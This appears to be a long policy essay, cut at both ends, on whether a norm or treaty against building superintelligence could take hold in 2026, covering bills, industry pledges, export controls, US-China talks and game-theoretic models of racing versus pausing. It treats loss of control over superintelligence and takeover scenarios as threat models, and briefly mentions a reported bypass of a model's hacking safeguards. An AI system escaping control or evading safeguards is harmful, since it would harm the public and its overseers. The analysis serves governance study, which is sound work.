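In mid-September 2026, Vice-President J. D. Vance was asked about AI safety on the All-In Podcast, a business and technology show. He complained that people at the frontier of AI were saying "we've built Frankenstein" and then proposing world government as the remedy. NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* quotes his answer, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop."

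The remark has all the parts of a norm, since it specifies who ought to do what. It also puts the burden of proof on the builders, as the land mine campaigners put it on governments. Vance had used moral language about AI before. Two weeks earlier, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026) reported his unease, and "dark energy" suggests something unclean as well as risky.

But Vance was arguing against regulation. He told companies not to come to the government for rules, and said that if the cat was already out of the bag, they should build defences. He also wanted Anthropic to give other firms the means to defend against its newest models' hacking abilities, and said he had heard that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was sincere. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, saw the half-sceptical tone as an act that other Republicans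 could copy as they looked beyond Trump. A politician can condemn builders to avoid having to restrain them, but Vance still seems to have expected his listeners to agree that someone building Frankenstein should stop.

AI companies had once promised to stop in some circumstances. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes commitments by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This reasoning is the familiar excuse that somebody else would build the system anyway, which treats building it as regrettable but reasonable.

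Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave up part of that excuse on 22 November. An Anthropic mathematician had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. Wang concluded that AI would probably soon automate its own research. In a post on X, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. He criticized the "lazy" view in his industry that superintelligence was inevitable and that the only task was to make it safe.

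Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the industry to take "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'" but did not offer to stop. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on that path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of Wang's essay but complained that Wang neither promised to slow down nor asked governments to intervene. Fithian thought the obvious alternative was to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China.

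Wang posted again the next day to defend Meta's record. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces the post. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and had helped to lead the "SI Accords" that its competitors had signed. He added that Zuckerberg had asked all the laboratories to devote most of their computing power to customers instead of recursive self-improvement. Wang evidently felt that Meta had to justify its conduct, but he defended its caution and did not explain why it should build superintelligence at all.

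His admission that "this path is not inevitable" may still help campaigners. If the head of a superintelligence laboratory thinks the industry has a choice, it is harder for others to claim that refusing would make no difference.

### Punishment

Jurkovich considers the reaction of others the best evidence that a norm exists. The bills of September 2026 would have made that reaction severe. The summary from Sanders's office proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, a term that normally means dissolving the company. It compares the prison term to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which is another attempt at grafting.

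Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Axios reported that the issue doesn't follow the usual division between left and right. Sanders and Bannon both oppose the spread of data centres. In November Sanders asked "the new Democratic majority" to ban superintelligence, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wanted Congress to act before 2027. The sponsors had introduced their bill only on 23 September, and it would expire unless the outgoing Congress passed it before its term ended on 3 January 2027.

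The British bill had even less chance of passing. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher briefly make the case for a new law. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group drafted the text with a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, as a first step towards an international agreement. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, lists 15 former ministers among them, along with Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories came from several parties and included John McDonnell of Labour and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith.

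The UK government refused to back the bill to ban superintelligent AI, saying it was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers had not ruled out narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Private members' bills seldom become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged that this one was unlikely to get much further without government support.

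Ministers did not claim that building superintelligence was acceptable. When they also rejected a "kill switch" for rogue AI, their spokesperson argued that acting alone would be ineffective, because blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). By 30 November Burnham was telling MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that he wanted the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI in November 2027.

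Nobody has yet suffered much for pursuing superintelligence. The lawsuits against OpenAI followed the hacking, and investors competed for Anthropic's shares in November. On 23 September the UN Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as invited experts on the danger their own companies were creating. Under the tobacco treaty's guidelines, by contrast, officials are supposed to meet cigarette companies only when they must.

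The White House gave them a similar role. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Wang was presumably citing. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it might be embarrassed about its poor controls but not about building superintelligence, because the accord assumes that the signatories will go on building it.

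Trump also told the UN that he opposed any international scheme to govern AI, and wrote online that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His view matters more than most leaders' because several of the leading developers are American.

Some of the social penalties have fallen on people who want a ban. People laughed at the Bloomington council member's ordinance, and some critics accuse those who predict disaster of advertising the industry by exaggerating its power. Such reactions show that in 2026 someone could lose more standing in some circles by proposing to forbid superintelligence than by proposing to build it. Early ridicule doesn't prove that a norm will fail, since newspapers also mocked the women who met at Seneca Falls.

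### Fear and blame

People who fear AI often condemn its builders, but not always. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, confirmed that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability of this happening within a decade above 10 per cent. Though he was at least as frightened as most of the public, he wrote in the same post that Anthropic was "trying its best". Coxon, by contrast, thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

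Polls suggest that a ban is popular, although the best-known ones come from groups that campaign on AI risk:

- In early September 2023 YouGov asked 1,118 Americans, on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, about the purpose of regulation. Sixty-three per cent said that it should aim to actively prevent AI superintelligence.
- In January 2025 YouGov asked 2,344 British adults for ControlAI whether they would support a law against developing "smarter-than-human" AI. Sixty per cent would.
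- Between 29 September and 5 October 2025 a survey of 2,000 American adults for FLI found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

The last figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want a delay, and a developer who expected to prove its system safe could agree with the second group. All three polls came before the Hugging Face break-in, so they cannot measure its effect. But they suggest that a majority was already willing to endorse a prohibition when asked.

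None of these questions was about shame. People can support a law against an activity without thinking much worse of those who do it, as the example of diplomats' parking showed. Pollsters could measure stigma by asking whether respondents would be embarrassed if their daughter joined a superintelligence team, or whether a university should accept a donation from the team's director. Most parents would probably still be proud of their daughter, partly because the job pays well.

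### Does "pacing" build a stigma or replace it?

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed and promised to match it, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". At the UN ten days later, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI.

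This language could help a stigma form. A company that agrees to pace itself admits that it can go too fast, which gives critics a standard to hold it to. Altman criticized companies that would slow down only if their rivals did. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but he too pointed to a launch that Meta had delayed for safety. Evaluators inside the companies might also notice dangerous work early, when outsiders usually can't. And delay can help a technology's opponents, as it did in Sweden, where the public turned against the bomb while Erlander kept postponing the decision.

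But people pace work they intend to finish. Pacing resembles the graded rule on gas that Hughes rejected, because it leaves the builders an acceptable way to continue. A company that takes three years instead of two to build a system has paced itself and still built it. Builders can also lead the campaign for restraint when it is framed as pacing, which makes them look responsible instead of disgraced.

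FLI's response shows that campaigners want much more than pacing. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for pacing but asked for a halt to recursive self-improvement, mandatory licences before companies develop a system, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. Those demands would forbid particular acts and attach blame to particular people, as a taboo must.

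In 2026 the language of pacing mostly replaced a stigma on building superintelligence with a milder one on racing towards it. Executives and the UN Secretary-General backed pacing within days, whereas no head of a leading AI company had backed the Statement after a year. Pacing gained support quickly partly because it required so little. It would be more useful to a taboo if companies also agreed on a capability that they would not develop at any speed. Critics could then accuse a company of going too far if it developed that capability, even slowly.

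## Would the taboo bind the states most able to build superintelligence?

The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable AI systems, stayed out of the joint call for human control that other leaders signed in September 2026. Similarly, states that cannot build uncontrollable superintelligence could accept a taboo against building it while the few that might be able to ignore the taboo.

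### How powerful states escape a taboo

The law sometimes exempts the most capable states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and China had met the condition little more than two years before the cutoff. The five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, so the other states could no longer threaten to let it lapse. The five still own most of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads.

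A government can also stay out of a treaty. More than 160 states joined the land mine treaty, which campaigners and smaller governments had pushed through, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never did. The stigma had some effect on states that stayed out, and American forces have laid hardly any anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991. But because the United States had never joined, it did not violate the treaty when it decided in 2024 to send mines to Ukraine.

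Even a rule that is the same for everyone becomes unequal if governments condemn their enemies for breaking it and excuse their friends. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol when it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. The League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but left out oil and lifted the sanctions within months, while Britain and France still hoped for Italian help against Germany. Half a century later, Western governments went on helping Iraq after it had gassed Iranian troops.

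A taboo on superintelligence could apply unequally. A treaty might license American and Chinese projects, or the two governments might refuse to join one. American officials might also call a Chinese laboratory reckless while calling the same work in California responsible.

### India's objection and the treaty of 2017

India was among the first countries to campaign against nuclear weapons. In 1954 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for an end to nuclear tests, and in 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi presented the United Nations with a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2010. Yet India refused to sign the NPT because the treaty restrained only countries without the bomb. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in an article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

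Critics called this hypocrisy. Realists point out that India had lost a border war to China in 1962, two years before China tested its first bomb. But India may have been sincere. In *What made the modern world hang together* (2014), the political scientist Ayşe Zarakol argues that a state can absorb a norm and still reject it outwardly, whereas constructivists often assume that a government will comply with a norm it accepts. She thinks that non-Western states in particular may refuse to comply because they are acutely aware of where the norm came from, not because they can't tell what is good or don't want to do it. She traces this reaction to the colonial past of the international order. She also objects that constructivists usually credit outside influence when such states comply and blame the states themselves when they don't.

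Her argument matters for AI because a refusal to join a ban would be ambiguous. Officials in Delhi or Brasília might be as frightened of uncontrollable superintelligence as anyone in Washington and still reject a prohibition that Washington had written. Campaigners who took that refusal as support for building superintelligence would be wrong, and shaming the officials could make matters worse.

Unfair arrangements can nevertheless last a long time. Zarakol (2018) argues in *Sovereign equality as misrecognition* that social hierarchies are very stable, partly because stigma keeps the lower party in its place. Almost every state has remained in the NPT despite its two classes of member. But India escaped much of the stigma by building the bomb and becoming useful to the United States. In 2008, at American urging, the countries that control nuclear exports agreed to let India buy reactors and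 fuel without joining the treaty. A government that expected a similar ban on AI could conclude that it should build first and negotiate afterwards.

Most non-nuclear states instead wrote a treaty with no exemptions. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it, Singapore abstained, and every nuclear-armed state stayed away. The United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. The treaty came into force in 2021, but no country has dismantled a warhead because of it.

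Non-nuclear states had more success in the 1960s, when their UN resolutions helped make using nuclear weapons shameful. This was probably because nuclear states could satisfy a taboo on use by continuing not to use the weapons, whereas the 2017 treaty would require them to give up weapons they already have. A ban on building superintelligence would require the United States and China to give up something their companies are already working towards.

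### Who has anything to renounce?

Few countries could train a frontier model today. According to the Hindustan Times editorial *The switch India doesn't hold*, a single training run now costs more than a billion dollars, about as much as the entire five-year budget of India's national AI programme. The editorial calls an Indian frontier model by next year "a fantasy".

Most governments could therefore renounce superintelligence and give up almost nothing, as the delegates of 1899 did when they renounced gas shells. A treaty with 150 members might be only weak evidence that the taboo had taken hold, even if it looked like a norm cascade. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, the United States and China would matter far more than the others.

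The other states would become relevant, though, as training became more efficient. The MIRI paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer might take a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but they suggest that a taboo would have to start with two countries and soon reach many more. Smaller states would find it easier to commit before they could build superintelligence, as Sweden did with the bomb.

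### A hierarchy based on access

In June 2026 the American government briefly restricted who could use an AI model, much as the NPT restricts which states may have nuclear weapons. Anthropic had just released two versions of its most capable model: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, for a small number of vetted partners. On 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards against using the model for hacking. It thought the problem was minor, but switched off both versions for all customers to comply.

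An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department soon withdrew it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that exporting the models no longer required a licence (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and Anthropic had restored access worldwide by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

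Many Indians thought the order showed where their country ranked. India has more Claude users than any country except the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blackout* reports that two weeks earlier, after sustained lobbying, India had reportedly won access to the restricted kind of model to protect its critical infrastructure. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had been granted access too. Both lost it overnight. The New Indian Express' *Holding Fable embargo as mirror* compares the government to an authority that can shut a shop India had thought it could always use. It adds that some Indians were already calling the cut-off a gift that would push the country to develop its own technology, as they believed the embargo after the 1998 nuclear tests had done.

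By late June, India said that Washington had promised it continued access. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) reports the assurance alongside the growth of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that want secure supplies for AI. Access was starting to look like a benefit of siding with the United States.

The episode is only limited evidence of a lasting hierarchy. It ended within three weeks, and Americans lost access to the models too, because the company could not sort its users by nationality. The order also did not express any stigma against building AI, since the government objected to foreigners using the model and did not suggest that Anthropic was wrong to make it.

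The controls on advanced chips have lasted longer and affect who can build. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into close allies with easy access, a large middle group with limits, and countries such as China that were mostly shut out. The Trump administration never enforced it. Instead it changed the terms country by country, and in different directions:

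- In January 2026 it relaxed the rules for China. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse licences for certain chips with a review of each case. The text in the Federal Register limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States.
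- On 16 November it tightened them. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and that the new rule adds five more and formally rescinds Biden's.
- The same rule covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence for any data centre they know will give such companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to very roughly 2,500 Nvidia H100s.

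The five added countries are Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the government wanted to stop smugglers from diverting chips through them, and that the rule appeared as Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping. Singapore had endorsed the call for human control of AI two months earlier, so supporting restraint did not earn it better access to chips.

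A real ban would need tools like export controls, and the MIRI draft includes controls on chips and the equipment for making them. But the United States now uses such controls to stay ahead while its own companies keep building AI. If American officials told their Chinese counterparts that superintelligence was too shameful to build, the Chinese could reasonably suspect another attempt to keep China behind.

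### Three designs

An equal prohibition would forbid everyone to build superintelligence, as the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids everyone to make nerve gas for war. The MIRI draft is close to this, because its limit on training applies to the United States and China as much as to Chad. But the United States and China would run the agreement as the only initial members of its Executive Council, and they could admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. The researchers argue that a small council can change the rules faster. The council of the Chemical Weapons Convention has 41 members, elected from every region.

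Under this design, the states with the most authority would also give up the most, and the draft lists the loss of America's lead among its drawbacks. States that refused to join could face sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. The researchers expect most countries to join willingly once they understand the risks, perhaps in exchange for security and access to AI infrastructure. The inequality could return when the ban ended. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for "strong public buy-in" before a ban is lifted, but doesn't specify which countries' publics must agree. If Washington and Beijing decided between them that superintelligence had become safe, their companies would be best placed to build it.

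A second possibility is a monopoly, in which the United States and China continue building and keep the technology from everyone else. This resembles the NPT and would be the easiest design for the two countries to accept. Few people openly propose it, but existing policies could lead to it. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither account mentions a limit on building more capable systems.

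The NPT could exempt five states and still be useful, because each additional nuclear power increased the danger and the five had their own reasons not to use their weapons. A taboo against uncontrollable superintelligence that exempted the United States and China would exempt the countries most likely to build it, and a single system might be enough for a catastrophe.

Middle powers could instead start a ban without the leading AI states, as they did without the major military powers on land mines and in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. They have few frontier AI companies to protect, and countries that distrust both Washington and Beijing might find the rule easier to accept from them. But Americans could dismiss it as a moral rule from countries that have nothing to lose by following it.

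Some middle powers have more than moral influence. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of their memory. Together, the three governments could slow every frontier developer. That would be a great risk, because Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection. So far, this leverage has strengthened the existing hierarchy among states, as when the Netherlands restricted ASML's sales to China partly at American urging.

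Only a prohibition that applies equally to all states meets the strong form of the taboo. A ban among middle powers might help bring this about by making it embarrassing for the two leading states to demand restraint from others while continuing their own development.

### Would a ban cage the rest of the world?

Some opponents of superintelligence fear a monopoly as much as they fear the technology. They expect that whichever countries build it first will prevent others from following, by force if necessary. Nuclear non-proliferation denied most states one kind of weapon, but a monopoly on superintelligence might deny them new medicines, materials and ideas, except on terms set by the owners, and they might never catch up. These opponents cite Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances, as an example of how promises to a weaker state can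 be broken.

This objection is strongest if superintelligence can be controlled. An uncontrollable system would not serve its owner, so the sole right to build one would give a state no advantage. India could complain that the NPT let other countries keep weapons that made them powerful, but that complaint would not apply to a rule that stopped every country from building a machine likely to harm its builder as well. On this view, a ban enforced equally protects poor countries, which would share in the disaster without having had a say in the decision to build it.

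A government, like the AI companies, could support a taboo on uncontrollable systems and insist that its own was not one of them. The word "uncontrollable" would then separate approved owners from everyone else, as the 1967 cutoff date does in the NPT. To prevent this, states without frontier companies would need a real say in judging whether a system could be controlled. Powerful states tend to resist such judgement by others. When the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice in 1994 whether it was ever lawful to use nuclear weapons, the United States, Britain and France urged the court not to answer.

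## Would rivalry defeat the taboo, and could the taboo do harm?

A realist would expect a prohibition on superintelligence to fail even if the United States and China accepted it at the same time, because each government would depend on its rival's compliance for its own survival. Other sceptics worry that a taboo might last and make matters worse, for example by driving the work into secret laboratories.

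### The realist case

A country with nuclear weapons is hard to conquer, because it could destroy its attacker's cities even after losing a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how AI might end this protection by finding every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by making a missile defence that works. A state with such an AI would have what they call a "strategic monopoly", and its rivals would be defenceless. Superintelligence would also speed up later military inventions, so the lead could keep growing. None of the technologies that governments have renounced offered a comparable advantage.

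Some scholars doubt that the advantage would be so great. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite others who expect spies to copy any breakthrough quickly. But governments that fear conquest will act on that fear even if these scholars are right, and it would be hard to deter them with the prospect of disgrace.

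A government would also find it hard to check that its rival was complying. Inspectors can count aircraft and missiles, but AI is hard to count, and tests of what a system can do are imprecise. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper written with help from AI tools, compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and concludes that AI is harder to restrain on all of them. Its civilian and military uses are difficult to separate, newcomers can enter the field more cheaply, and it has no substitute.

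Dasdan explains failures of restraint by five conditions: many actors choose independently, each has an option that harms the rest, each does better by taking it whatever the others do, all would be better off if nobody took it, and nobody can enforce restraint. His example is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years while diplomats discussed rules for such weapons. A drone helps the army that launches it, but critics of the realist case deny that a state would do better by building a machine it could not control.

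Prestige is another reason to build superintelligence. When France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, President de Gaulle announced that the country was stronger and prouder. Trump used similar language about AI in November 2026. According to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, he described the United States and China as the only leading players and said, "Whoever wins SI wins." A taboo against building superintelligence cannot form easily if presidents celebrate the achievement in advance.

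Yet a race needs at least two countries, and Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In the autumn of 2025, however, Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach it, backed by more than $53 billion. A commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited that plan when he warned that an American ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

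### Why a race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the realist assumptions and argue that racing would still be a mistake. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. A state would then see a rival's superintelligence project as a mortal threat and have good reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project was finished.

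A racing state could avoid this danger in only three ways, and Katzke and Futerman reject them all. Its rivals might not have recognized the value of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. It might work in secret, but its energy use, suppliers and researchers' movements would probably give it away. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Spying by rivals would not solve the problem either, because stealing the work would erase the state's lead, and failing to steal it would give them more reason to attack.

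The racing state could also lose control of what it built. A system able to overwhelm the Chinese armed forces could, if nobody controlled it, overwhelm the American ones too. So the more power realists expect superintelligence to have, the worse they should expect an accident to be. Katzke and Futerman add that even an obedient system would give its owners enough power to overthrow a democracy at home.

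Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear state going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect sabotage instead, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under it, states would hold back because they feared sabotage, even if they saw nothing shameful in building superintelligence. A taboo might strengthen this deterrent, because building superintelligence would no longer look harmless and the saboteur would seem less like an aggressor. But it could also give a government a respectable excuse to bomb a rival it had falsely accused of building superintelligence.

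### How the answer turns on the chance of losing control

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose two equally capable states must each race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one builds a superintelligence and controls it, that state gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If the winner loses control, both states lose 100. The table shows state A's average result under two beliefs about how likely the winner is to lose control.

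| State A | State B | A's result if the chance is 2 per cent | A's result if the chance is 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 7.8 | −12 |
| Holds back | Races | −11.8 | −28 |
| Races | Races | −2 | −20 |

At 2 per cent, A does better by racing, whether or not B races. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get −2 instead of the 0 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Dasdan sees AI development.

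At 20 per cent, racing alone would leave A 12 worse off, so A holds back if it expects B to. If it expects B to race, it races too, because −20 is better than −28. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman think the contest over superintelligence is one. In this example A should hold back as long as it thinks B is less than 60 per cent likely to race.

The pattern changes when the chance of losing control is one in eleven, about 9 per cent, the point at which the expected gain from winning alone equals the expected loss. If losing control were ten times as bad, the pattern would change at about 1 per cent.

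A state that fears defeat as much as disaster must trust its rival much more before it will hold back. If the loser of the race lost 100 instead of 10, A would race even at the 20 per cent risk once it thought B more than about 21 per cent likely to race. In a similar example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own system and a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if they did not. If they thought the two outcomes equally bad, they would build.

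A taboo could change the calculation by making each state more confident that the other was holding back, and by lowering the payoff from racing. A state that put the risk at 5 per cent would gain 4.5 by racing while its rival held back, so a disgrace that meant a loss of 5 in allies, staff and trade would be enough to stop it. The same disgrace would not stop it if the rival was already racing, because racing would leave it at −10 and holding back would leave it at −14.5.

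More elaborate models give similar results. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that cooperation becomes more stable once states think the risks of hurrying exceed the advantage of being first. Their model assumes that one of the two countries will build AGI, so it can represent how carefully they build it but not a taboo against building it at all.

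Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let states pause. They measure the cost of losing control, C, against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ (W ÷ (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, which they put at 0.85. σ is the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both act alike. If the winner takes everything, the states are evenly matched and uncertainty is low (W = 1, q = 0.5, σ = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.6. Under a companion formula, a state would pause even against a racing rival only if C reached about 8.9. Doubling σ lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less certain to succeed. If one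 state is well ahead, the leader may find it rational to pause while the laggard races to catch up.

Their preprint, which has two authors from the Future of Life Institute, makes assumptions that favor pausing. In its model, a pause carries no risk, and one state still ends up with a safe superintelligence. A taboo with no end date would not offer that reward. Even so, in all these models, rivalry alone doesn't determine the outcome. Leaders' beliefs about control matter at least as much, and the people best placed to advise them are often those building the systems.

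### What the US–China dialogue has produced

After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments announced talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

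On 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Six days later the US government tightened its chip controls, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

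At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the presidents added the understanding about humans in military decisions. Bessent's fuller account, in AsiaOne, limits it to "major" operations. He said competition would not affect the agreement, but also that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards. The same week, the United States and China joined Russia in declaring again that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The United States and China have published no similar declaration about a superintelligence that nobody controls, and none of their announcements commits either country to leave a system unbuilt.

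The dialogue could still help with a trust dilemma. Officials who compare tests may come to hold similar views of the danger, and a warning about an accident is easier to believe if it comes through a channel that already works. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed the Partial Test Ban Treaty within two months. But a hotline is useful to governments that intend to keep competing, and so far the AI channel looks like that kind of hotline.

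### Could a taboo drive the work into hiding?

In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug enterprise and came to employ tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had advised Nixon's government, found this explanation plausible for years, then led the investigation that disproved it in the 1990s. Defectors had exposed the programme by then, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

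The Soviet germ warfare program was decades older than the Convention, but the Convention gave the government a stronger reason to hide it. Secrecy made the accident in Sverdlovsk worse, because doctors there didn't know what they were treating. A hidden superintelligence project would likewise have no outside evaluators, and its staff could not ask other experts for help if the system began to behave strangely.

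Supporters of a ban can reply that the Convention had no inspectors and that germs can be grown in ordinary-looking factories, whereas the data centres that train frontier models are hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman go further and call a superintelligence project "highly distinguishable" from civilian AI. That claim looks less convincing in 2026, when companies use the same data centres to serve customers and to develop their next models. Hidden work would also become a greater danger as training became cheaper. Without inspection, a state could therefore secretly break the taboo, as the Soviet Union broke the Convention.

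### Would less careful people take over?

When the United States banned alcohol in 1920, licensed brewers and distillers closed or changed products, and bootleggers took their customers. Some bootleggers sold liquor containing wood alcohol, which blinded or killed people. A stigma on superintelligence might similarly drive out the companies that most value their reputation.

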